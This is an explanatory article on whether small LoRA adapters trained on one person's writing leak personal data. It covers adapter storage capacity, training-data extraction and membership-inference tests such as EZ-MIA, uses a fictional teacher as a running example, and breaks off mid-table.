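# Whether small adapters trained on one person's writing leak personal data

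## What a personal adapter is and what it could reveal

A personal adapter is a small file of weights, trained on one person's messages, posts or documents, that makes a general-purpose language model write or answer like that person. The pretrained model, called the base model, doesn't change, and anything learned from the person's text is stored in the adapter. Adapters take little computing power to make and are easy to copy, and in 2026 two research groups trained them on ordinary phones. The privacy question is what somebody else could learn about the writer from the file or from the answers of a model that uses it.

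### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The training program runs a text through the model and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is called the loss. The program then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. One full run through the texts is called a pass, or epoch. The procedure treats a writer's phone number the same way as the writer's turns of phrase, because a higher probability for either one lowers the loss.

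Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each person would need a complete copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights fills about 14 GB. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, avoids the copy. It leaves each chosen weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (a/r)BA

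If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has size d_out × r and A has size r × d_in. The number r is the rank, and a is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so before training their product is zero and the tuned model behaves exactly like the base model.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in models of about seven billion weights, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 (0.78%) of the full matrix. In general, B and A together hold r × (d_out + d_in) weights, so doubling the rank doubles the file size. A complete adapter covers many matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at rank 4. This shrank the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

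### How people make personal adapters

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that train one shared adapter on all users' data from methods that give each user their own. The data can be a profile, past conversations with a model, documents and reviews, or a list of ratings. A shared adapter often requires users to send this data to a provider, so the survey presents per-user adapters as better for privacy.

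Much of the later work on per-user adapters builds on a two-stage method from *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained the base model, Llama-2-7B, on the task, using data from many other users, and merged the result into its weights. Then, for each of about 100 of the most active users per task in a public benchmark, they trained a separate rank-8 LoRA adapter on that user's history alone, in two or three passes. The histories were short, averaging 56 items for people who tag films, 121 for people who write tweets and 960 for people who review products. At the item lengths in the paper, a film tagger's history comes to roughly 5,000 tokens and a product reviewer's to roughly 200,000.

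The resulting file is small too. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, count 4.19 million weights per user for this recipe. At two bytes per weight, that is 8.39 MB, about the size of a few phone photos. A service with 1,024 users would need 8.60 GB to store all their adapters.

What an adapter is trained to predict matters a good deal. In the product-rating task, the review is part of the prompt and the loss is computed only on the star rating that follows, so training gives the adapter little push to reproduce the reviews' wording. The tweet histories contain only tweets, so Tan and colleagues trained those adapters to predict each next token of the tweet. An adapter meant to write like a particular person needs this kind of training, so evidence from rating and tagging adapters probably understates how much text a style adapter retains.

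Training an adapter on a phone can take hours. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained rating adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro from histories of 405 to 987 reviews. Three passes came to between 0.64 and 2.35 million tokens. Each training example included up to four of the user's earlier reviews in its prompt, so some reviews went through the model more than three times. Training on the shortest history took 1.74 hours and about half a battery charge, while the longest used up a full battery and needed a charger to finish. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, ran a nightly update of an existing adapter on two Android phones. It took about eight hours, with an external cooler attached.

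Some newer systems skip per-user training. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, trained in advance on many users, that takes a description of a new user and outputs a finished adapter. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes generating adapters this way entirely on the user's device. These adapters aren't trained through repeated passes over the writer's text, which should make word-for-word memorization less likely, but their weights still depend on what the writer wrote.

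Sui and colleagues looked for directions of change shared by one group of users' adapters, then checked them against other people's adapters. They found that 32 directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the other adapters' changes (measured by squared size), compared with less than 1% for random directions. So a large part of each adapter reflects the task or the way people in general write. This doesn't limit how much personal data could leak, because a detail such as a street address makes up very little of anyone's writing and could be stored in a small part of the file.

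### Where the files end up and who can use them

Some adapters stay on the phone that trained them. A campus health app built on *MobileFineTuner*, a 2025 software framework, trains an adapter on smartwatch records and stores it locally. Other adapters are stored on a provider's server, which keeps one copy of the base model in memory and swaps in the current customer's small adapter file. Still others are uploaded to public model hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them and the uploader cannot recall the copies. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) lists among the method's advantages that people can detach the trained matrices from the model, share them and reuse them.

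Someone with white-box access to a model has its weights, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, with or without their probabilities. A stranger who chats with a tuned model on a website has black-box access. The company that hosts the model and anyone who downloads its weights from a hub have white-box access.

A person who holds the adapter can usually get the base model too. The correction BA works only with the W it was trained with, so whoever shares an adapter has to say which model it fits, and the common file formats record the model's name. The base models in the experiments above come from the Llama, SmolLM and Qwen families, whose weights are free to download. But a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model normally keeps both the adapter and the base model to itself, and a phone maker may ship a base model that is hard to copy off the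 device.

An attacker who has both the adapter and the base model can run any text through the model with and without the adapter and measure how much the adapter raises the text's probability. This comparison corrects for some sentences being easy to predict for any writer. Merging the adapter into the base model before publication does little to prevent this, because subtracting the original weights W from the published weights W′ recovers the adapter's update, (a/r)BA, apart from rounding.

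A common argument for on-device training, made by Geyko and colleagues, is that it keeps the user's history, and everything computed from it, on the phone. This is true only while the adapter stays there too. Once the owner uploads the file or lets others query the model, the privacy risk depends on how much of the history the weights retain. Tan and colleagues (2024) present owning one's adapter as a gain in privacy, but they also warn in a short ethics note that a personalized model "might inadvertently reveal personal details".

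### Three kinds of leak

Suppose Ines Marek, a fictional schoolteacher, trains an adapter on 600 of her emails and uploads it to a public hub so a friend can draft the school newsletter in her voice.

**Membership inference** means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. Marek's headmaster has received an anonymous letter of complaint and suspects she wrote it. He runs the letter through the model with and without her adapter, finds that the adapter makes the letter far more probable, and concludes that it was among her emails.

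**Training-data extraction** means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. For example, a stranger types "You can reach me at" and the model completes the line with Marek's private phone number. Unlike the headmaster, who needed the letter, the stranger doesn't need to have any of her emails beforehand.

**Attribute inference** means deducing a fact about the writer, whether or not the training text states it. Marek never mentions in her writing that she has diabetes. An insurer has the model write fifty messages about an ordinary working day, notices how often they mention fixed snack times and forgotten test strips, and guesses that she is diabetic. The insurer can do this even if the model reproduces none of her sentences. Such a guess can harm the writer even when it is wrong.

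The examples require different evidence. A test may recognize training emails well even if nobody could extract them, because checking a text you already have is much easier than producing it from nothing. Failed attempts at extraction are also weak evidence about the insurer's method.

### Overfitting and the two scores

Overfitting means that a model does better on its training texts than on comparable unseen texts. In a made-up example, the base model has a loss of 3.3 per token on Marek's emails. After training, the loss is 2.1 on the 600 emails in the training set and 2.8 on other emails of hers that she left out. The drop from 3.3 to 2.8 is ordinary learning of things that carry over to new emails, such as her style, her usual topics and the names of her colleagues. The further drop of 0.7 is overfitting, since it occurs only on the emails the model was trained on.

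Most membership tests rely on this gap. They give each text a score, such as how much the adapter lowered its loss, and treat a high score as a sign that the text was in the training data. The comparison texts have to come from the same writer. If they were strangers' emails, all of Marek's emails would score high by comparison, including those she left out, and the test would be measuring authorship instead of membership.

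Two numbers describe how well such a test works. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random training text above a random unseen one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of training texts the test flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts. Guessing would give a detection rate of 1%.

Two tests with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at 1% false alarms. A test that recognizes one training text in ten with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of only 0.55, but its detection rate is about 11%. Another test might give all training texts slightly higher scores without being certain about any of them. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the same AUC goes with a detection rate of about 1.6%. Because AUC averages over all emails, it can look harmless even when a person's most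 sensitive email is in the recognizable tenth.

### Why one writer is a special case

Most research on leakage from language models is about data from many people. Training an adapter on one person's writing changes both the risk and how it should be measured.

A personal adapter has many weights relative to the text it is trained on. In Tan and colleagues' data, a rank-8 adapter's 4.19 million weights come to about 20 per token of the average product reviewer's history and about 800 per token of the average film tagger's. A later section covers how much text a given number of weights can hold in practice. Training may not use all that capacity. The recipe uses a low learning rate and makes only about 42 updates to the weights for the average film tagger, which leaves little opportunity for memorizing. A hobbyist who finds the imitation too weak may well train for longer and at a higher learning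 rate.

One person's texts also repeat the same facts. If each of Marek's 600 emails ends with a signature that includes her phone number, the model is trained on that number 1,800 times in three passes, but only three times on a story she told once. Counting distinct emails is therefore a poor measure of a particular fact's exposure, and deleting one email that contains the phone number would change almost nothing.

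The small amount of text also makes the tests less precise. If a researcher holds back 50 of a person's texts as unseen examples, one false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 2%, so a rate of 1% cannot be measured for that person. Pooling many writers makes lower rates measurable, but it hides any writer whose adapter leaks far more than the others.

A personal adapter's file name, or the account that uploaded it, often identifies the writer. Nobody needs a test to find out whether Marek's writing was used. The open questions are which texts were included and what they reveal, and any extracted fact can be linked to her immediately. When the training data comes from thousands of contributors, even the presence of someone's text may be a secret, and an extracted phone number may not be linked to any particular person.

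Her style is harder to protect, because the adapter exists to learn it. Spelling, slang and sentence length hint at age, region and schooling, and anyone who reads the output of a model that imitates them well can pick up the same hints. Training probably couldn't remove these hints without weakening the imitation. For attribute inference, a fair baseline is what an attentive reader would guess from a few pages of Marek's real emails. An adapter adds to the risk if it lets people guess more than that, or if it lets people who would never have seen the emails make such guesses.

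## Measurements of how much an adapter can store

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the storage capacity of adapters in bits. An adapter's number of weights doesn't directly show how much text it can hold. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The method comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to whole models.

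### Counting bits with random text

If a model gives a text probability p, a compression program that uses the model can compress the text to about −log₂ p bits, called its code length, and later recover it exactly. Code length is the loss summed over the tokens instead of averaged, and converted to bits (one unit of loss is about 1.44 bits). Training on a text makes it more probable, which reduces its code length, and the size of the reduction shows how much the weights now hold about the text.

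With ordinary writing, part of the fall only reflects the writer's general style. Tan, Du and Feng avoided this problem by training on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token carried 11 bits, as a token does when it is equally likely to be any of 2,048 possibilities. A sequence therefore carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. One random sequence gives no help in predicting another, so a model that knew exactly how the researchers had made the sequences would still need 704 bits for each. If a training sequence has a shorter code than that, the adapter must have stored something about that particular sequence:

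memorized bits = sum over all training sequences of max(0, 704 − code length)

A sequence that takes 100 bits to encode after training adds 604 bits to the total, and one that still takes 750 adds nothing. The researchers repeated the training with sets of different sizes. A small set can't fill the adapter, and the adapter may not learn any of a very large set in the time allowed, so they divided the largest total by the number of trained weights.

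The measure is strict for models already trained on language. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, needed 1,068 bits on average to encode a random sequence, because it assigned low probability to random text drawn from a limited set of tokens. Training on the largest set reduced this to about 840 bits for unseen random sequences, because the adapter had learned what random text looks like in general. But after 16,000 updates, every training sequence still needed at least 704 bits, so the method recorded zero storage. The published capacities are lower bounds, because the method doesn't count partly learned sequences and longer training might store more.

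### Bits per weight

On a small model that the researchers pretrained on Wikipedia text, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. On the larger Qwen2.5 models, adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits. The 2.0 figure is for the version with 1.5 billion weights and may be too low, since the largest set of sequences tested gave the highest reading and a larger one might have raised it.

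These figures are close to the roughly 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues found when they trained small models from scratch. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight file don't store training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per weight, from a version of the method in which models memorize random labels. Two bits per weight is a reasonable working figure for an adapter, but the amount varies with the set-up.

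How much an adapter can store depends on its position in the model as well as its size. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately. With the same number of trained weights, adapters on the MLP parts stored more than adapters on the attention parts. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, found a similar gap with ordinary training data. On an eight-billion-weight model, an attention adapter with 250 million weights learned less well than an MLP adapter with 240 million. Leaving adapters off the MLP parts might therefore reduce leaks, though it may also make the model worse at imitating the person's writing.

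Tan, Du and Feng attached adapters to a frozen model whose weights were still at their random starting values. These adapters could store as much as adapters on a pretrained model, once training could also adjust the overall scale of the model's output scores. For random text, then, the storage capacity seems to come from the adapter and not from anything the base model has learned. With real writing, the adapter has less to store because a good base model already predicts much of the text.

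Tan, Du and Feng estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with seven billion weights can store about 10 megabytes. The figure can be reproduced for Llama-2-7B, where a rank-16 adapter on every weight matrix in the layers has about 40 million trained weights. At 2 bits each, that is 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The adapter file is about 80 megabytes, at two bytes per weight. The 10 megabytes are compressed information, so they correspond to a much larger amount of plain text, which normally takes up eight bits per character on a disk but contains far fewer bits of information.

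### Half a million words in one adapter

Suppose Marek trains an adapter on everything she has typed in ten years, a total of 500,000 words. At six characters per word, including spaces and punctuation, that is three million characters. To compare this text with what an adapter can store, we need its size in bits.

Estimates of the information in English text have clustered around one or two bits per character for decades. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists Claude Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3, which came from asking people to guess the next letter, and a later estimate of 1.77 from a million characters by a single author. Newer estimates use language models to predict the text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, which is about one bit per character at three to four characters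 per token. *Llamazip* (2025), which tested a language model as a compression program, reports a higher average of 2.07 bits per character.

Personal messages probably belong toward the upper end of the range. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that characters in web text take fewer bits to encode as the model is given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. A two-line text message is too short to benefit from this, and it may be full of nicknames and typing errors that no base model would predict.

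Marek's half million words therefore contain roughly 3 million bits at one bit per character, or 6.2 million at 2.07 bits per character. The table compares these figures with the capacity of two adapters at 2 bits per weight. One is the rank-8 adapter from the per-user recipe, with 4.19 million weights, and the other is the rank-16 adapter, with 40 million. The film tagger and the product reviewer are the average users in the per-user recipe's data, with their text counted at 3.7 bits per token.

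| Training text | Information | Share of rank-8 capacity (8.4 million bits) | Share of rank-16 capacity (80 million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagger, about 5,000 tokens | 0.02 million bits | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Product reviewer, about 200,000 tokens | 0.7 million bits | 9% | 0.9% |
| 500,000 words at 1 bit per character | 3.0 million bits | 36% | 4% |
| 500,000 words at 2.07 bits per character | 6.2 million bits | 74% | 8% |

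Even the rank-8 adapter has room for all of Marek's text. At one bit per character, filling the rank-16 adapter would take about 13 million words, more than most people write in a lifetime. It would be too small for Marek's text only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The margin is much smaller for the rank-8 adapter, especially because its size matches that of an adapter on attention matrices alone, which can store less per weight.

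Anyone with the base model can measure bits per character instead of guessing. Thinking Machines point out that the total loss during the first pass over a dataset gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize it. The actual number can be lower, partly because some of the text becomes predictable once the adapter has learned the writer's habits, which it needs to store only once.

These results don't show that Marek's adapter would contain her emails, because the capacity experiments were designed to store as much as possible. They used a high learning rate and up to 16,000 updates, whereas the per-user recipe uses a few dozen updates for a short history. After 4,000 updates on the same 1,600 sequences, an adapter had stored 57% of the available bits at the lowest of three learning rates and 86% at the highest.

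In the made-up example of Marek's 600 emails, the overfitting gap of 0.7 comes to about one bit per token. The base model needed about 4.8 bits per token, so the adapter would hold about a fifth of the information in the emails as details specific to them.

### Rank and word-for-word recall

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied how memorization grows with rank in two models of about eight billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained adapters to reproduce passages of up to 10,000 tokens, replacing between none and all of the words with random tokens, and also to recall made-up phone books. Their "parametric memory law" describes how far training lowers the loss:

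ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here ΔL is the fall in average loss per token, r is the rank and ℓ is the length of the text. The constants C, α, β and b are fitted separately for each model and kind of text. Doubling the rank multiplies the first term by 2^α, and doubling the length divides it by 2^β. The formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation in every setting. The fit leaves out adapters whose loss had dropped to 0.69 or below, so it shouldn't be used to predict the fall in loss once a text is nearly memorized.

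The model recalled more phone book entries as the adapter's rank increased. The phone books for Qwen3-8B had roughly 100 to 3,200 entries, and the adapter was in the MLP part of a single layer. Averaged over all phone book sizes, exact recall of the numbers was 2% at rank 1, 38% at rank 4 and 99.5% at rank 32.

Other studies have also found that higher-rank adapters can store more, with diminishing returns. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested ranks from 2 to 1,024 and found that each adapter's recall dropped once the amount of material exceeded a limit, which rose with rank. The amount stored per weight was highest at low ranks. This does not fit well with a fixed number of bits per weight, although Back and colleagues measured how many tokens an adapter could handle before its score fell below a threshold, not how many bits it stored.

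Low rank does little to stop an adapter from memorizing a few facts. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used rank 1, the lowest possible, on an eight-billion-weight model. After ten passes through the training data, the adapter had learned all of the facts when given 500 that were new to the model, and 98% when given 3,000. Even at rank 1, the adapter had about 1.8 million trained weights across the layers they chose, or about 590 for each of the 3,000 facts.

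A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the model can recite the text. If an adapter is certain of 199 tokens in a 200-token passage but gives the remaining one a probability of only 0.1, the average loss is about 0.01, which looks like perfect memory. But a model that always writes its most probable token will probably get that one wrong, and then have to continue from a sentence that was never in the training data. Xu and colleagues saw this happen in some adapters, which had an average loss near zero but got almost no tokens right when generating freely. In one set of experiments with random text, a single position was the first point of failure in 28% of the failed attempts. A token with a probability above 0.5 avoids this kind of error, because no other token can be more probable. Someone who samples many continuations can sometimes get past a low-probability token, so the failure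 only partly protects the writer.

Morris and colleagues also found that models can store text without being able to reproduce it. For some of their models, a test for recognizing training texts scored 0.97 out of 1, but the researchers couldn't get those models to complete any of the texts.

Xu and colleagues also show that the amount an adapter stores depends heavily on the training method. They changed the training so that it worked only on tokens the model still gave a probability below 0.5. With random text and a rank-128 adapter on Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of tokens recalled correctly from 40% to 100%. The adapter was the same size in both cases, so ordinary training had left much of its capacity unused.

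### Planted secrets under two kinds of training

Tan, Du and Feng planted secrets in a task's training data to see what an adapter stores while it learns something useful. The data consisted of invented personnel records, and the secrets were eight-digit numbers that appeared only as answers. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers that don't start with zero, so each secret contained log₂(90,000,000) ≈ 26.4 bits. They trained a rank-4 adapter applied to all layers of the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

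One group of adapters learned by supervised fine-tuning, the next-token training that personal adapters use. After three passes over the training data, they had kept 4.5 of the 26.4 bits of a number planted there once, and 23.8 bits of a number planted 16 times. Keeping 4.5 bits improves the odds of guessing the number from 1 in 90 million to about 1 in 4 million. With 23.8 bits, the odds are about 1 in 6, so an attacker who can query the adapter repeatedly would soon have the number.

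An adapter of this kind has about 2.2 million weights, enough to store more than 4 million bits, so lack of capacity can't explain why the single copies fared so badly. At the learning rate the researchers used, three exposures to a number weren't enough to store it, while 48 nearly were. The phone number in Marek's email signature is like the repeated secrets, while a door code she mentioned once is like the single copies, unless she trains the adapter for many more passes.

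The other group was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a program scored each one. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. These adapters stored none of the secrets, even those planted 16 times. On a task that both methods learned to the same accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as reinforcement learning did.

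GRPO never shows the model the right answer and can only reinforce what the model has already written. With eight answers per question, 16 copies and three passes, the model gets 384 attempts at a secret. If it guesses evenly among all eight-digit numbers, its chance of ever hitting the secret is about 1 in 230,000. When all eight answers are wrong, they all score zero, so training doesn't favor any number over another. Supervised training directly raises the probability of the correct digits, even if the model would never have produced them.

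Thinking Machines reach a similar conclusion from information theory. Supervised training can take in some information from every token of a text, while this type of reinforcement learning gets roughly one bit from each scored answer, and nothing if the model never earns a reward. In their example, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. These bits could still add up to a secret if the model were rewarded for partly correct guesses, so the protection depends on secrets being hard to guess and on the scoring giving no partial credit.

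For now, this doesn't much help someone who wants an adapter that writes like them, because Tan, Du and Feng tested rewards for correct answers, not for style. A reward for drafts that sound like Marek might teach an adapter her style without ever presenting her phone number as the correct answer.

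## Tests of whether a given text was in the training data

When a model stores part of a text, the probabilities it gives to the text's tokens change, and membership tests are designed to detect that change. The simplest test computes the tuned model's average loss per token on a text and counts the text as training data if the loss falls below a threshold. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, but many texts have a low loss under any model, including models that were not trained on them.

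### Easy texts and memorized texts

The simplest test treats low loss as a sign that a text was in the training data, but loss can also be low because the wording is common. Suppose an adapter was trained on Marek's email telling a colleague how a goat got into the staff room, but not on one that reads "Please find attached the minutes of last week's meeting". If the tuned model's loss is 3.1 on the first email and 1.2 on the second (invented figures), the test will pick the wrong one. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, call texts like the second over-represented and attribute many of the simple test's false positives to them.

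The base model shows how easy each email was before Marek trained anything. Suppose it gives the minutes email a loss of 1.5 and the goat email a loss of 4.4. The adapter then lowered the first by only 0.3 and the second by 1.3, so ranking the emails by the size of the drop puts the goat first. As a formula:

score(x) = S(x; base) − S(x; tuned)

Here S is the average loss per token of the text x. A positive score means that the adapter made the text more probable, and a higher score is stronger evidence that the text was in the training data. Some papers define S as the negative of the loss, which requires swapping the two terms.

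Multiplying the score by the number of tokens gives the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole text. This ratio can be very large even for text that wasn't in the training data. In the earlier example, training lowered the loss on Marek's unseen emails from 3.3 to 2.8 because the adapter had learned how she writes. For a 100-token email, a drop of 0.5 per token makes the email e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, times more probable. So when the headmaster finds that her adapter makes the anonymous letter far more probable, he hasn't shown that she trained on it. He would also need to know how much the adapter raises the probability of other letters she wrote but left out of the training data.

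Subtracting the base model's loss corrects for how easy a text is to predict in general, but not for how typical it is of Marek. If the tester has similar texts, a reference model tuned on them could correct for some of that too. Fu and colleagues found that tests of this kind became much weaker as the reference texts grew less similar to the training data. To address this, they prompted the tuned model for new texts and trained the reference model on those.

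### Fifteen tests on nine combinations

Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, applied the base-model correction to a range of existing tests and compared fifteen tests. They tuned three models on each of three datasets: news articles with a category label (AG News), conversations with a chatbot (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Each training set had 8,000 or 10,000 items. They trained rank-4 adapters on all the linear layers for three passes over the data. The loss covered every token of each item, including the instructions and questions, as it would for an adapter meant to copy someone's writing.

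For each adapter, the researchers then tried to distinguish 512 training texts from 512 unseen texts in the same dataset. The table gives the AUC of the best test.

| Base model | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.592 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.721 | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

On Llama-2, one test, Min-K%++, performed best all three times. It uses only the tokens the model rated least likely, and compares each one's log-probability with those of the other possible tokens at that position. On the medical questions, subtracting the base model's score raised the AUC of Min-K%++ from 0.689 to 0.775, but that of plain loss only from 0.600 to 0.609. On the news articles, plain loss gained more, rising from 0.648 to 0.705, while Min-K%++ rose from 0.735 to 0.765.

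With 512 texts on each side, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, so the Llama-2 results are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The GPT-2 XL figures are closer to 0.5, and reporting the best of fifteen tests inflates them slightly, because a real tester wouldn't know in advance which test to pick.

The number of passes made a large difference. After ten, the best AUC came close to 1.0, especially on Llama-2. By then the loss on unseen texts had started to rise again, so someone who was checking the model's quality would have stopped earlier. Ran and colleagues chose three passes as a fair picture of ordinary practice. A hobbyist who keeps training until the imitation sounds right could easily go past that. (When the researchers trained with differential privacy instead, the scores fell to about 0.5.)

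They also found that, on news articles, the base model generally worked better as a reference than a model tuned on a different news dataset. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used a reference model tuned on held-out texts from the same dataset as the target model. It had a higher AUC than the base model in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tried, although they tested fully fine-tuned models, not adapters. The two results would both make sense if a reference model works better when its tuning data is more similar to the target model's. If so, Marek's school, which has thousands of her other emails, could run a better test than a stranger who has only the adapter and the base model.

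### Why an earlier study found no leak

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published two years before *LoRA-Leak*, reported that LoRA strongly resisted membership tests. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test on GPT-2 XL detected 1.0% of the training examples, the same as guessing. The training settings don't look especially safe, since the adapters had rank 16 and training made five passes over just 200 to 600 examples at ten times the learning rate that Ran and colleagues used later.

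The test was weak, though. Wen and colleagues assumed a tester who sees only the model's predicted label and its probability, and they used plain loss without using the base model to correct it. The tasks were all classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A model that has learned such a task also gives the right label a high probability on new reviews, so that probability does little to distinguish them from the reviews it trained on. The researchers also adjusted the training until the adapters performed about as well as a prompt containing four examples, which may have limited memorization. They found that training examples had a lower loss on average than unseen ones, and they called their results a lower bound.

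*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) provides better evidence that the test was at fault. It reports the results of several tests on the same rank-16 adapter for Llama-2, trained on 10,000 news texts from AG News.

| Test | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.691 | 1.6% |
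| Base model's loss minus tuned model's loss | 0.844 | 3.8% |
| Fu and colleagues' test, with a reference model trained on generated text | 0.898 | 15.8% |
| EZ-MIA, the researchers' own test | 0.961 | 46.7% |

This adapter would have seemed nearly as safe as Wen and colleagues' 2023 adapters if it had been tested only with the plain loss test. That doesn't prove the 2023 adapters leaked, since nobody seems to have run a stronger test on them, but their result can't count as evidence that adapters are safe.

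The table also shows that a method can have a high AUC and still identify few training texts at a low false-alarm rate. The base-model correction has an AUC of 0.844 but identifies fewer than 4% of training texts at such a rate. Ran and colleagues reported only AUC, so we can't tell from their study how many texts a careful tester could have identified with confidence.

Some of the difference between the two studies comes from the adapters rather than the tests. Both studies trained Llama-2 adapters on AG News for three passes at the same learning rate, yet the same base-corrected loss test scored 0.844 for Ilić and colleagues and 0.705 for Ran and colleagues. Ilić and colleagues used a higher rank and cut running text into pieces of exactly 128 tokens. Ran and colleagues kept each article in a fixed template with its instruction, so all their items shared some wording, which probably diluted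 the signal.

### The tokens a model gets wrong

EZ-MIA, short for "error zone membership inference attack", ignores every token that the tuned model would have predicted correctly. At each remaining position t it takes the change in log-probability that the adapter caused:

δ(t) = log p_tuned(t) − log p_base(t)

The score is P/N, where P is the sum of all the increases and N is the sum of all the decreases, counted as positive numbers. A score of 3 means the probabilities of the writer's actual words rose three times as much in total as they fell.

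Suppose the goat email contains the sentence "The goat ate my lesson plans again." The probabilities below are invented. Each word counts as one token, and the first word is left out because nothing comes before it.

| Word | Base model | Tuned model | Is it the tuned model's top guess? | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goat | 0.001 | 0.004 | no | +1.39 |
| ate | 0.05 | 0.10 | no | +0.69 |
| my | 0.15 | 0.12 | no | −0.22 |
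| lesson | 0.01 | 0.03 | no | +1.10 |
| plans | 0.60 | 0.75 | yes | not counted |
| again | 0.04 | 0.03 | no | −0.29 |

P is 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 3.18 and N is 0.22 + 0.29 = 0.51, so the score, P/N, is about 6.2. Whether that is high depends on the scores of sentences that were not in the training data. Because the score is a ratio, doubling every δ would leave it unchanged. This helps with texts full of rare words, which show large swings in both directions whether or not they were in the training data. A plain sum would make some of those swings look like memorization.

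Wrong guesses are useful to look at because training pushes hardest on correct tokens to which the model gave a low probability. A language model computes a raw score for every possible token and then turns the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.40 for "plans", which starts at 0.60, and 0.999 for "goat", which starts at 0.001. The log-probability of "goat" also has more room to rise. It can go up by 6.9 before the token reaches certainty, compared with 0.51 for "plans". Unseen texts don't get this direct push, so their probabilities change only through what the model learned from other texts.

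For the AG News adapter, Ilić and colleagues counted how often the correct token moved up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Where the tuned model's prediction was wrong, the correct token had moved up 56% of the time in training texts and 48% in unseen ones. Where the prediction was right, the figures were 15% and 13%.

The exact formula seems to matter less than the choice of positions. In a smaller experiment on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, P/N had an AUC of 0.895 when computed over tokens the model guessed wrong and 0.797 over tokens it guessed right. The share of wrongly guessed tokens whose probability had gone up did slightly better than P/N, at 0.904.

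This helps explain how a model can show signs of having been trained on a text that it cannot recite. If Marek's tuned model always wrote its most probable next word, it would get five of these six words wrong, but those five words are the evidence that the sentence was in the training data.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Ilić and colleagues also trained each of three models twice on the same 10,000 pieces of BBC news text (the XSum dataset), once with full fine-tuning and once with a rank-16 adapter. The table gives the EZ-MIA results, with detection rates measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

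| Base model | Full fine-tuning: AUC | Full fine-tuning: detection | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
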